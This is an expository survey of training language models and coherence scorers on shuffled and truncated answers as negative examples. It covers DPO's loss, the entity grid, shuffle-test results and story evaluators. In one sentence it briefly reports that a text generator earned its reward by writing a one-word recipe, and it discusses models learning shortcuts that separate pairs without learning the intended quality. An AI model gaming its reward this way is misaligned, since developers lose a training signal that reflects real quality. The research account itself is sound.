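# Shuffled and Truncated Text as Negative Examples for Coherence and Completeness

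## What are shuffled and truncated negatives?

One common way to improve a language model's answers is to train the model on pairs of answers to the same question, with one answer in each pair marked as worse. Researchers call the worse answer a negative. People or other models usually write negatives, but a short program can also make them by damaging good answers. A shuffled negative contains the good answer's sentences, unchanged, in a different order. A truncated negative is the good answer cut off before its end.

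### One answer, damaged three ways

Suppose someone asks how to get limescale out of a kettle, and how often to do it. A good answer might run to five sentences:

- s1: Fill the kettle halfway with equal parts water and white vinegar.
- s2: Bring it to the boil, switch it off and leave it for an hour.
- s3: The acid in the vinegar dissolves the limescale during that time.
- s4: Then pour the liquid away and boil fresh water twice to remove the taste.
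- s5: Do this every two months, or monthly if your water is hard.

Here are three negatives that a program could make from it.

| Damage | Resulting text |
|---|---|
| Shuffled: s4, s1, s5, s3, s2 | Then pour the liquid away and boil fresh water twice to remove the taste. Fill the kettle halfway with equal parts water and white vinegar. Do this every two months, or monthly if your water is hard. The acid in the vinegar dissolves the limescale during that time. Bring it to the boil, switch it off and leave it for an hour. |
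| Cut at a sentence boundary, after s4 | Fill the kettle halfway with equal parts water and white vinegar. Bring it to the boil, switch it off and leave it for an hour. The acid in the vinegar dissolves the limescale during that time. Then pour the liquid away and boil fresh water twice to remove the taste. |
| Cut in mid-sentence, inside s4 | Fill the kettle halfway with equal parts water and white vinegar. Bring it to the boil, switch it off and leave it for an hour. The acid in the vinegar dissolves the limescale during that time. Then pour the liquid away and boil |

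The shuffled version still contains every instruction, but it is hard to follow. It opens with "Then", although nothing has happened yet. "Do this" now seems to mean filling the kettle, and "that time" seems to mean the two months between treatments. The version that stops after s4 reads smoothly, and only a reader who has seen the question would notice that "how often" is missing. The version cut off inside s4 is obviously incomplete, even to a reader who hasn't seen the question.

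### Coherence, cohesion and completeness

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Discourse Coherence*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, define coherence as the relationship between sentences that separates real discourse from a random assemblage. They borrow an example of text without it: "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He likes spinach." The pronoun links the two sentences, but readers can't see why the second follows the first. Links such as pronouns, connectives and repeated words give a text cohesion, which this example has even though it lacks coherence.

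Many relations between sentences have no word to mark them. In the kettle answer, s3 gives the reason for the hour's wait in s2 without using the word "because". Jurafsky and Martin report that the Penn Discourse Treebank, a corpus in which annotators labelled such relations, contains roughly 18,000 with an explicit connective and 16,000 without. *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (2025) treats coherence as depending on both the things a text keeps mentioning and the relations between its statements. Shuffling disrupts both, and some of the disruption is not visible in any single word.

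Researchers relate cohesion to coherence in different ways. *CoheSentia* (Maimon and Tsarfaty, 2023) follows the linguist Tanya Reinhart, who made cohesion one of three conditions for coherence. The other two are consistency (the sentences can all be true in the same world) and relevance (they bear on the topic and on one another). *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025), a scheme for grading explanations, puts cohesion under language and coherence under content. Separating the two is more useful for judging negatives, since a model could learn to use pronouns and connectives correctly without learning to organize an explanation.

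Reinhart's list still helps locate the damage. Every sentence of the shuffled kettle answer is still about descaling a kettle, so relevance survives. Consistency mostly survives too, although a phrase like "that time" occasionally ends up referring to the wrong thing and makes a statement false. Shuffling breaks cohesion and the order of the steps. Human raters care a good deal about cohesion. Maimon and Tsarfaty had people mark the faults in 500 stories by the model GPT-3 and then score each story for coherence. The number of cohesion faults correlated with the score at −0.81, compared with −0.63 for consistency faults and −0.44 for relevance faults. However, the model produced these faults by itself, without any shuffling, and Maimon and Tsarfaty warn that reordered sentences are only a stand-in for the incoherence readers normally encounter.

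Annotators of real preference data use an even broader notion of coherence. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human judgements on model answers, they lower the coherence and clarity rating for contradictions, blatant repetition, irrelevant content, unwarranted changes of style and, in most cases, a reply in the wrong language. Shuffling produces hardly any of these flaws, but researchers have long relied on it. The usual reasoning, which *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) states as a hypothesis, is that a coherent text follows a logical sequence and shuffling breaks it. The shuffle test, the task of telling an original document from a copy with its sentences permuted, is based on this premise.

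An answer is complete if it covers what the prompt asked for and has a proper ending. *PA-RAG* (2024), a training method for systems that answer from retrieved documents, makes incomplete answers by removing some of the useful documents and letting the model answer from the rest. Such an answer can end properly and still leave things out. The kettle answer cut after s4 fails in much the same way, while the one cut inside s4 also breaks off mid-clause.

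Truncating a text at a sentence boundary does little harm to its coherence, because pronouns and connectives mostly refer to what came before. If the whole text is coherent, its opening usually is too, which makes the truncation hard to notice. (An answer cut off after two of three promised steps is an exception.) In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), language models gave feedback on stories that the researchers had corrupted in several ways. The models rated stories with deleted sentences as perfect at a rate of 0.21, barely below the 0.23 for untouched stories, and they detected swapped sentences more often. Deleting sentences from a story is not quite the same as cutting off an answer, which can be checked against its question, but both leave a text with nothing visibly wrong in it.

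### How a language model assigns probability to an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, an older model, splits "don't" into "don" and "'t". Given a prompt *x* and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including the end token, usually written EOS for "end of sequence". According to *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, the response is essentially complete once EOS appears, and only padding can follow.

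To find the probability of a whole response, multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it, and then multiply by the probability of stopping. Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, give the formula for a text on its own. With a prompt added, and with *y* = (*y*₁, …, *y*ₜ) up to a last ordinary token at position *T*, it becomes

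$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(\text{EOS} \mid x, y)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where π is the model and *y*₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before position *t*.

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) derives the end token's factor as the probability that a text is exactly *y*, given that it begins with *y*. If one in a thousand of a model's answers begins with s1 to s4, and the model stops there in a fifth of those cases, then s1 to s4 has probability 0.001 as an opening and 0.0002 as a finished answer. A truncated negative with an end token after the cut is therefore a different event from one without it, even though the visible text is the same.

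Changing the probability of this one token can greatly affect a model's output. In *The Devil is in the EOS*, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025) took three models that write short image captions and trained them further only to lower the probability of the end token, without giving them longer captions to imitate. On one test set, PaliGemma's captions doubled in length and those of a version of BLIP-2 more than tripled. The captions also described more of what was in the images, but included more invented detail. GPT-4 rated their coherence from 1 to 5, and the score fell from 3.59 to 3.25 for PaliGemma and rose from 3.13 to 3.27 for the version of BLIP-2. Captions can evidently become much longer and more informative with little change in how well their sentences fit together.

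### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair is a prompt with a chosen response and a rejected one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes it as a triplet (*x*, *y*_w, *y*_l), with *w* for the winner and *l* for the loser. In the kettle example, *x* is the question, *y*_w is the intact answer, and *y*_l is any row of the table above.

Several training methods can use such pairs, and direct preference optimization, or DPO, is among the simplest. Its predecessor worked in two stages. Developers first fitted a reward model, which gives each response a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and then used reinforcement learning to raise that score without letting the language model drift far from a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. The best solution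 to the two-stage problem multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(*r*/β) and divides by a constant *Z*(*x*), so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, says that the probability of *y*_w beating *y*_l depends only on the difference between their rewards. *Z*(*x*) is the same for both responses, since it depends on the prompt alone, and it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing but the two language models:

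$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where } \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- π_θ is the model in training, and θ stands for its adjustable parameters.
- π_ref is the reference model, which does not change.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference.
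- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- 𝔼 is the average over all preference pairs in the data.

ρ(*y*) is the log-ratio of a response. It is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less probable. The expression inside σ is the margin. Training usually starts with π_θ equal to π_ref, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the margin grows.

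Two features of this loss matter for damaged text. First, the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. Second, Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's contribution to the gradient is weighted by σ(−margin), apart from the constant β. That weight is 0.5 at the start and about 0.018 once the margin reaches 4. A pair that the model has learned to separate therefore has little further effect on training, regardless of what the model used to separate the two responses.

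The log-ratio of a response is also a sum over its tokens. The probability of a response is a product, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. If the end token counts as the last token, *y* at position *T* + 1, then

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T+1} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Training can make every word in a response more likely and still make the whole response less likely, if the probability of the end token falls enough. Suppose a response has two words and an end token. If training raises the probability of the first word from 0.5 to 0.6 and of the second from 0.2 to 0.3, but lowers that of the end token from 0.4 to 0.2, the log probabilities change by 0.182, 0.405 and −0.693, which add up to −0.105. This matches the change in the probability of the whole response,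 which falls from 0.040 to 0.036, a ratio of 0.9, whose natural logarithm is −0.105.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) gave this sum a firmer theoretical basis in *From r to Q\** by deriving DPO with each token as a separate decision. The resulting margin is the sum of per-token log-ratios for the chosen response minus the corresponding sum for the rejected one. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the sum gives every token the same weight, so the few words that determine whether an answer is good can be outweighed by the many that do not. The formula also does not divide by the number of tokens.

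Length bias is the tendency of data, judges or objectives to favour longer answers regardless of quality. A truncated negative always has fewer words than the original answer, while a shuffled negative has the same number.

### Why make negatives by rule?

The most obvious reason to use shuffled and truncated text as negatives is cost, since human judgements are expensive. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists a family of methods that avoid them by deleting, repeating, inserting, substituting or reordering parts of existing texts. *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Feng, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) defines its "truncation negatives" in one line, as the true continuation cut at a random position with an end token appended. Shuffling can also produce many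 negatives from a single text. Five sentences have 119 orders besides the original, and ten have more than 3.6 million.

The other advantage is that the developer knows what is wrong with the rejected answer. In ordinary preference data, the two responses often come from separate sources and differ in many ways. Jiang and colleagues argue that when the responses are largely unrelated, the differences are often superficial, such as differences in style, and the model may learn those. A damaged copy differs from its original in one respect that the developer chose, but this does not guarantee a better pair. When Jiang and colleagues had a language model spoil the good response, instead of improving the bad one as their method does, performance dropped notably. The model rewrote the response rather than mechanically cutting or shuffling it, but the result suggests that closely matched pairs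 can still be poor training data.

Shuffling or truncating an answer by rule also doesn't guarantee that the result is worse. If the kettle question lacked its second half, the answer that stops after s4 would be as good as the full one, perhaps better. The training data would still label it worse, making it a false negative. Similarly, an answer that lists five sights in Lisbon may be just as good in any order. Lan and colleagues describe false negatives as a recurring problem with automatically made training data, mainly when a model generates the negatives or a program picks them from a corpus for their similarity to good answers.

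Even when the damage is real, the model may learn to avoid a different fault from the one intended. The developer who shuffles the kettle answer hopes to teach the order of an explanation, but a model could separate that pair by learning that good answers do not begin with "Then". Cutting the answer after s4 is meant to teach the model to answer both halves of the question, but it might learn only to delay the end token. For the cut inside s4, it would be enough to learn that answers end with a full stop. Each of these is a shortcut, a surface feature that lets the model separate chosen from rejected answers, and so widen the margin, without learning the quality that the pair was meant to teach.

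## How did coherence research come to train on shuffled documents, and what did the models learn?

Coherence researchers began using shuffled documents in the early 2000s, long before DPO, first to evaluate programs that put sentences in order and then to train models that score coherence. By 2021 such models picked the original over the shuffled copy almost every time. But several of them did little better than chance on real summaries and translations, and larger pretrained models have closed only part of that gap.

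### The entity grid

Linguists had long observed that coherent texts keep returning to the same few people and things, and tend to mention them in prominent grammatical positions. Barzilay and Lapata (2008), in *Modeling Local Coherence*, turned this observation into features that a program can compute. Their entity grid has a row for each sentence and a column for each entity, meaning a person or thing that the text mentions. Take a story of four sentences:

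1. Anna bought a bicycle.
2. She rode it to the lake.
3. The lake had frozen.
4. Children were skating on it.

In its grid, S means the entity is the subject of the sentence, O means it is the object, X means it has some other role, and a dash means the sentence doesn't mention it.

| Sentence | Anna | bicycle | lake | children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | O | – | – |
| 2 | S | O | X | – |
| 3 | – | – | S | – |
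| 4 | – | – | X | S |

Pronouns count as mentions, so "she" goes in Anna's column. If a sentence mentions an entity twice, the grid keeps the more prominent role.

The next step is to read down each column, two sentences at a time. Anna's column gives the transitions SS, S– and ––. The four columns have three transitions each, 12 in all. Four symbols allow 16 types of transition, and each type's share of the 12 becomes a feature of the text.

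Suppose a program puts the sentences in the order 3, 1, 4, 2: "The lake had frozen. Anna bought a bicycle. Children were skating on it. She rode it to the lake." The transitions change a lot.

| From one sentence to the next, the entity is | Original | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| present in both (SS, OO, XS and so on) | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| present, then absent | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| absent, then present | 2 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
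| absent from both | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

In the original, entities stay for a while and then leave. In the shuffled copy they come and go.

Barzilay and Lapata's model gives a text the score *w* · Φ, where Φ is the list of shares and *w* a list of weights. Training looks for weights that satisfy

$$w \cdot \Phi(\text{original}) > w \cdot \Phi(\text{permutation})$$

for as many pairs as possible. A weight of 1 on every transition in which the entity is present twice, and 0 on the rest, would give the original story a score of 0.33 and the shuffled one 0.08. Barzilay and Lapata let a support vector machine, a standard learning method, find the weights. They also used transitions across three sentences and counted frequent entities separately.

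The grid doesn't record some of the damage that a reader would notice. In the shuffled story, the children seem to be skating on a bicycle, but in the grid the "it" they skate on still refers to the lake. Barzilay and Lapata worked out what each pronoun referred to before shuffling and kept those links afterwards, because software that resolves pronouns performs almost randomly on shuffled text.

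### Why shuffle, and what does shuffling assume?

Researchers trained on shuffled documents mainly because shuffling produced training data without anyone having to judge a text. Barzilay and Lapata generated up to 20 permutations of each of 100 news reports about earthquakes and 100 official reports of aviation accidents, which gave them roughly 2,000 training pairs per subject. The method was also familiar, because earlier researchers had used permutations to evaluate sentence-ordering programs.

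In return, they had to assume that the author's order is coherent and that a good model should prefer it to any other. They didn't rank permutations against each other, since nobody knew which were better. They also acknowledged that a text often has several acceptable orders. The story about Anna has at least one more: "The lake had frozen. Children were skating on it. Anna bought a bicycle. She rode it to the lake." This order reads well, and with the simple weights above it scores 0.25, close to the original. In a training set, it would still be wrongly treated as a negative example. Random permutations of a ten-sentence news report rarely read this well, which is probably why the assumption did little harm in this line of work.

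The full model ranked the original first in 87.2% of the earthquake pairs and 90.4% of the accident pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell to 67.0% when the model was trained on earthquake reports and tested on accident reports, and to 69.7% the other way round. Barzilay and Lapata found this drop puzzling because the grid contains no words. Their explanation was that entity transitions also reflect style and genre, so the model had partly learned how a particular kind of report usually reads.

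Like Maimon and Tsarfaty later, they doubted that shuffled text fully represented real incoherence. For a second experiment, they asked 177 volunteers to rate the coherence of summaries, most of them machine-generated. The best grid model agreed with the ratings on 83.8% of test pairs, but it had learned from rated summaries rather than shuffled text. The experiment showed that the features were useful for real text, but not whether training on shuffled text was also useful.

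### From grids to neural networks

Later researchers mostly used articles from the Wall Street Journal, again with 20 permutations each, and replaced the grid's features with neural networks. The grid scored 81.6% on this test. Neural versions of the grid reached 84.4% and then 88.5%, and two models from 2019 passed 90%.

A document has so many possible sentence orders that training can sample only a tiny fraction of them. *A Cross-Domain Transferable Neural Coherence Model* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by scoring only pairs of neighbouring sentences and averaging the scores over the document. To make a negative example, it replaced the second sentence of a pair with another from the same document, because a sentence from elsewhere might differ in topic, genre or style, and the model could learn to detect those differences instead of incoherence. With its best sentence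 encoder, the model reached 95.49%. Its scores were also statistically associated with the "rewrite" flag on Wikipedia articles of ordinary length, which is weak evidence that it had learned something readers care about.

Moon, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Neural Coherence Model*, combined features of neighbouring sentences with a summary of the whole document. They also changed the loss, because an ordinary ranking loss penalizes all of a shuffled document, including any stretches identical to the original. Their loss compared the original and shuffled documents window by window and set the required margin to zero wherever the windows matched. DPO makes no such exception for sentences that shuffling leaves intact, although it does condition each token on everything before it.

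### Harder versions of the shuffle test

Xu and colleagues pointed out that the standard test is easy for long documents, since a random permutation differs from the original in many places and a model needs to detect only some of them. Their model did much worse at insertion, which requires putting a removed sentence back in its original position. It placed 33.79% of sentences correctly.

Moon and colleagues kept the shuffled text closer to the original by shuffling only within windows of three sentences, in articles of more than ten sentences. Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2020) ran five coherence models on the same tasks in *Rethinking Coherence Modeling*. When one window was shuffled, Moon and colleagues' model scored 67.3%, against 93.2% on full shuffles, and the entity grid fell to 53.9%. Reversing the whole document made the test easier for Xu and colleagues' model, which scored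 99.6%, because the model uses only neighbouring pairs of sentences and reversal puts every pair in the wrong order. A score on shuffled text is therefore hard to interpret without the permutation distance, which is how far the shuffled order lies from the original.

Sentence ordering is harder still because the model receives only the shuffled sentences and must put them in the right order, without a second version to compare. A lucky guess is unlikely with so many possible orders, but the usual scoring also counts every sensible alternative as a mistake.

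The idea also entered the pretraining of general language models. BERT, released in 2018, learned partly by next-sentence prediction, which means predicting whether two passages were adjacent in a document or came from different places. A model can often do this by checking whether the passages share a topic. ALBERT, a more compact successor from 2019, instead used sentence-order prediction, a shuffle test with only two blocks of text. It learned to predict whether two consecutive passages were in their original order or swapped. Both passages come from the same document, so comparing their topics doesn't help.

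### The 97.8% result

In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021), Laban, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained model much bigger than earlier coherence models, on the Wall Street Journal pairs. After ten minutes of training on one graphics card, the model reached 97.8% accuracy on the test set.

Laban and colleagues suspected that RoBERTa had learned to recognize shuffled text by features that otherwise have little to do with coherence, rather than becoming an excellent judge of coherence. They didn't identify any such features, but one might be how an article opens. News articles usually start by introducing the people involved, so a copy that begins with "He added" has probably been shuffled. They proposed keeping the test but no longer training models for it. A model that has never seen shuffled text can't have learned its peculiarities, so a good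 score should be better evidence that it can judge coherence. This rule excludes sentence ordering as a training task, and by the same logic it would exclude ALBERT.

A language model needs no training for the test because it already assigns a probability to every text. Laban and colleagues calculated the log-probability of each document's original and shuffled versions and labeled the less probable one as shuffled. They used news, US bills and Reddit stories, and cut each document to its first 20 sentences.

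| Model, without training on shuffled text | News | Bills | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 47.2% | 92.0% | 74.8% |
| GPT-2 medium | 91.2% | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| GPT-2 large | 73.2% | 99.3% | 90.6% |
| BERT base | 73.2% | 96.1% | 86.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 82.3% | 94.8% | 96.7% |

The medium version of GPT-2 came within a few points of the best earlier model that had trained on the task. Laban and colleagues conclude that larger models do better. This holds for bills and Reddit, but on news the large version scored 18 points below the medium one. They thought it unlikely that next-sentence prediction had given BERT an unfair advantage, because RoBERTa did better on average without training on it.

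The main lesson for preference training is that a language model usually gives the original order a higher probability than a shuffled one, even without training on shuffled negatives.

Laban and colleagues then made the test harder by shuffling blocks of sentences instead of single sentences. In a 20-sentence text cut into blocks of five, at most three of the 19 joins between sentences can change, and everything within a block reads normally. A reader has to follow how the larger parts fit together to notice the shuffling.

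| Sentences per block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, news | 97.5% | 94.5% | 93.0% | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-2 medium, news | 95.3% | 91.4% | 89.5% | 87.4% | 85.3% |
| GPT-2 medium, bills | 98.7% | 98.0% | 96.9% | 95.9% | 94.5% |
| GPT-2 medium, Reddit | 89.5% | 76.9% | 66.1% | 59.1% | 53.8% |

(The paper doesn't explain why GPT-2 medium scores 95.3% on single-sentence shuffles of news here and 91.2% in the main comparison.)

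Averaged over the three kinds of text, the model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 77.9%. The second figure isn't directly comparable with the human 94%, because people were tested only on news, where the model trailed them by about nine points at block size five. The human readers were a small group, the researchers and one hired proofreader, and they needed about 40% more time for the larger blocks. The most informative result is on the Reddit stories, where GPT-2's accuracy ended close to chance. Its success on the ordinary test with those stories must have depended largely on the joins between single sentences.

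### Do shuffle-trained models rank real text well?

Mohiuddin and colleagues had tested this directly a year earlier. They trained five coherence models on shuffled Wall Street Journal articles and then had them rank real news texts. In one task, the models had to rank a human translation above a machine translation of the same document, across 20,680 pairs. Annotators who compared samples of these translations found the human ones more coherent. The other tasks compared the models' rankings of summaries with people's rankings. Abstractive summaries are in the system's own words, and extractive ones consist of sentences copied from the source. The agreement scores correct for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

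| Model | Full shuffle | Human over machine translation | Agreement, abstractive summaries | Agreement, extractive summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity grid | 81.6% | 51.8% | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Neural grid | 84.4% | 54.8% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Neural grid with word embeddings | 88.5% | 49.3% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Xu and colleagues | 91.8% | 48.7% | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Moon and colleagues | 93.2% | 43.4% | 0.68 | 0.35 |

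The two models with the best shuffle scores were the worst on translations and on extractive summaries. Five models are too few to show that training on the shuffle test makes a model worse at other tasks, and the abstractive comparison used only 60 pairs of summaries. But nothing in the table suggests that gains on shuffled text carried over to the other tasks.

One plausible reason, offered by Mohiuddin and colleagues, is that translation systems mostly worked sentence by sentence, so the human and machine versions have their sentences in the same order. A model trained to detect misplaced sentences has none to detect in either version. The machine version has other faults, such as sentences that each make sense but don't connect.

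Retraining on pairs of human and machine translations improved Moon and colleagues' model from 43.4% to 77.4%. Evidently its design could learn the task, and the shuffled data had been the obstacle. It is less clear how much of the improvement reflects coherence, because the model could also have learned to recognize the odd wording of machine translations. Retraining helped the other models less, and two of the three grid models got slightly worse. The retrained models also did poorly on a dialogue task that required picking the next message out of 100. On conversations from a technical help channel, the best of them ranked the right message first 18% of the time, compared with 55% for the median entry in a public competition that used a slightly different selection of the data.

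### More negatives and harder ones

Perhaps the trouble was too few shuffled copies, or copies that were too easy to spot. In *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling* (2021), Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin examined both possibilities with XLNet, a pretrained model, and added a single layer to turn its representation of a document into a coherence score *f*. Their simplest version compared each original with one permutation. The next compared it with five at once, using the loss

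$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{f(D^+)}}{e^{f(D^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f(D_j^-)-\tau}},$$

where *D*⁺ is the original, the *D*ⱼ⁻ are the *N* permutations and τ is a constant. With a single negative this becomes −log σ(*f*(*D*⁺) − *f*(*D*⁻) + τ). Apart from τ, that is the form of the DPO loss, in which β times the log-ratio takes the place of the coherence score.

The full version used harder negatives. Jwalapuram and colleagues made 50 permutations of a document, scored them with the model as trained so far, and kept the five with the highest coherence scores. Training on these alone was unstable, which they attribute to the abrupt updates that very hard negatives cause. Some of the top-scoring permutations may also have been readable, which would make them false negatives. To stabilize training, the researchers added a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder and a queue of 1,000 earlier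 negatives.

Their tests were closer to real use than shuffled news. The tests included 12,000 pairs of machine summaries rated by experts, 1,046 pairs of story continuations by language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, Wikipedia passages in which one sentence came from another document, and short stories, each with a plausible and an implausible ending. All the models below trained on shuffled Wall Street Journal articles.

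| Model | Shuffled news | Summaries | Continuations (agreement with people) | Intruder sentence, Wikipedia | Story endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues | 94.1% | 46.3% | 0.463 | 56.0% | 49.4% |
| XLNet, one negative | 98.2% | 64.8% | 0.458 | 70.9% | 71.8% |
| XLNet, five negatives | 98.6% | 66.9% | 0.468 | 71.9% | 72.8% |
| XLNet, full version | 98.6% | 67.2% | 0.473 | 72.0% | 74.6% |

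Replacing the older network with a fine-tuned XLNet brought gains of 15 to 22 points on three of the four realistic tests. Using more and harder negatives then added one to three points. The 2.8-point gain on story endings is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it is less certain than the gain on summaries. XLNet also needed fine-tuning on the shuffled data. When Jwalapuram and colleagues froze the pretrained model and trained only the scoring layer, it was barely better than chance on summaries and story endings. Shuffled documents can evidently improve even a pretrained model, but the full version still ranked a third of the summary pairs wrongly.

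The kind of negative also mattered. Jwalapuram and colleagues trained XLNet on the same two sources, CNN articles and Wikipedia, once with permutations and once with intruder sentences. Permutations did better on summaries, scoring 65% to 67% against 53% to 58%, while intruder sentences did slightly better on continuations. They suggest that this is because summaries of one article contain much the same material, so order and connection distinguish them, while two continuations of a story can go in different directions. The two responses in a preference pair can likewise share much of their material or differ in content.

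Jwalapuram and colleagues also noticed that shuffling alone can't teach a model to ignore differences in length, because a shuffled document is as long as its original. Texts in real comparisons often differ in length, so they added random excerpts of the originals as positive examples, some only four sentences long. These excerpts were good texts cut short and labelled as coherent, whereas truncation methods use such texts as negative examples.

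Another remedy is to train models on more than sentence order. *A Novel Computational and Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment* (2023) describes a model trained jointly on tasks that reflect cohesion, consistency and relevance. Accuracy at predicting coherence scores rose by 27% on the *CoheSentia* stories and by 15% on the GCDC collection.

### What can recent language models do?

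GPT-2 and XLNet are now old models. The block-shuffle test doesn't seem to have been rerun on recent ones, but there are newer results on related tasks. In *BeDiscovER*, Li and Carenini (2025) tested several language models on seven sentence-ordering datasets, without training them on the task, and counted how often each model got the entire order right.

On five-sentence everyday stories, DeepSeek-R1 restored the original sentence order 77.1% of the time and GPT-5-mini 75.7%. On abstracts from a machine learning conference, GPT-5-mini reached 58.6%, close to the 61.2% of the best model fine-tuned for ordering. Longer texts were much harder. On research abstracts from the US National Science Foundation, GPT-5-mini reached 17.8%, against 30.6% for the best fine-tuned model. A specialized model from 2021 or 2023 still did best on all seven datasets, though sometimes narrowly.

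These figures probably understate what language models can do now. GPT-5-mini was a small model even in 2025, and stronger ones have come out since. Exact matching also counts good alternative orders as wrong, and a fine-tuned model has an advantage because it has learned each dataset's patterns. On the other hand, the datasets are public, and Li and Carenini warn that the language models may have seen the texts in training.

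Recognizing that a text is out of order is easier than repairing it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, altered 500 passages in nine ways and had Qwen3.5-27B, a recent open model, rate them for coherence from 0 to 10. They then measured how far the average rating moved from that of ordinary human text, in units of the normal variation between samples. Shuffling sentences moved it by 28.1 units, compared with 16.2 for inserted contradictions, 9.5 for reversed causes and effects, and 0.3 for harmless paraphrases. A second rating method with the same model produced the same ranking. The exact ratios depend on how heavily each kind of change was applied, but the model clearly detected disorder. A developer who trains such a model on shuffled negatives is therefore mostly teaching it a distinction it can already make, and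 giving it no practice with subtler faults such as contradiction.

Order also matters less to a model that only has to find an answer in the text. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), language models had to extract the final answer from worked solutions to mathematics, programming and science problems. Shuffling the lines of the solutions made almost no difference to the models' accuracy. A person would presumably have found the shuffled solutions harder to follow.

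## How did damaged text come to train evaluators and text generators?

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers also used damaged text to train evaluators, which grade machine-written text, and generators, which write it. The evaluators agreed with human ratings better than older metrics did, but they were poor at detecting events in the wrong order. Many popular metrics also gave truncated text as good a score as the full version. The generators improved modestly, and one of them learned to earn its reward by writing a one-word recipe.

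### Training an evaluator on spoiled stories

Lan and colleagues sort learned evaluators by where their training data comes from: human ratings, text damaged by rule, or one after the other. Guan and Huang (2020), in *UNION*, chose damaged text. They first looked at how story generators of the time went wrong. In 381 unreasonable stories by models such as GPT-2, annotators found conflicting logic in 67.5%, unrelated words or events in 56.2%, chaotic scenes in 50.4% and repeated plots in 44.1%. Guan and Huang then wrote four rules that put similar faults into human-written stories:

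- Repetition repeats a phrase of up to four words, or repeats a sentence and drops the one after it.
- Substitution replaces 15% of the keywords, with their opposites where possible, or swaps in a sentence from another story.
- Reordering puts the sentences in a random order.
- Negation adds or removes words such as "not".

Half of the negatives receive one kind of damage and the rest receive two to four. The program draws reordering most often, with a 40% chance on the first draw. These probabilities imply that about 63% of the negatives include reordering, but only 20% have reordering alone.

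The evaluator, built on BERT, learns to tell intact stories from damaged ones. It also learns to restore the original text, a task given a tenth as much weight in the loss. On 400 short machine-written stories, its scores correlated at 0.37 with human ratings, compared with 0.23 for BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, and 0.04 for a classifier that used real machine-written stories as its negatives.

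When Guan and Huang retrained the evaluator without reordering, the correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.23. Leaving out any other rule lowered it only to between 0.31 and 0.33. Reordering is the most common kind of damage, but its frequency can't fully explain the larger drop, because substitution appears in about 55% of the negatives and removing it had little effect.

None of the four rules truncates a story, and the evaluator's good examples included truncated stories. Guan and Huang's second dataset came from an online writing forum, where stories averaged 735 words, and they kept roughly the first 200 words of each, stopping at the end of a sentence. Training on these openings as good examples doesn't teach an evaluator to penalize a story for lacking an ending.

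### Are rule-made faults too artificial?

Ghazarian, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Plot-guided Adversarial Example Construction for Evaluating Open-domain Story Generation*, objected that stories damaged by rules don't resemble the mistakes real generators make. In their example, UNION's rules take a story about a girl's fishing trip, replace her chair with "a relaxer" and insert a sentence about a stranger's workout programme. An evaluator can learn to reject such text without learning much about the faults it will encounter in use. Ghazarian and colleagues wanted negative examples closer to the boundary between plausible and implausible stories.

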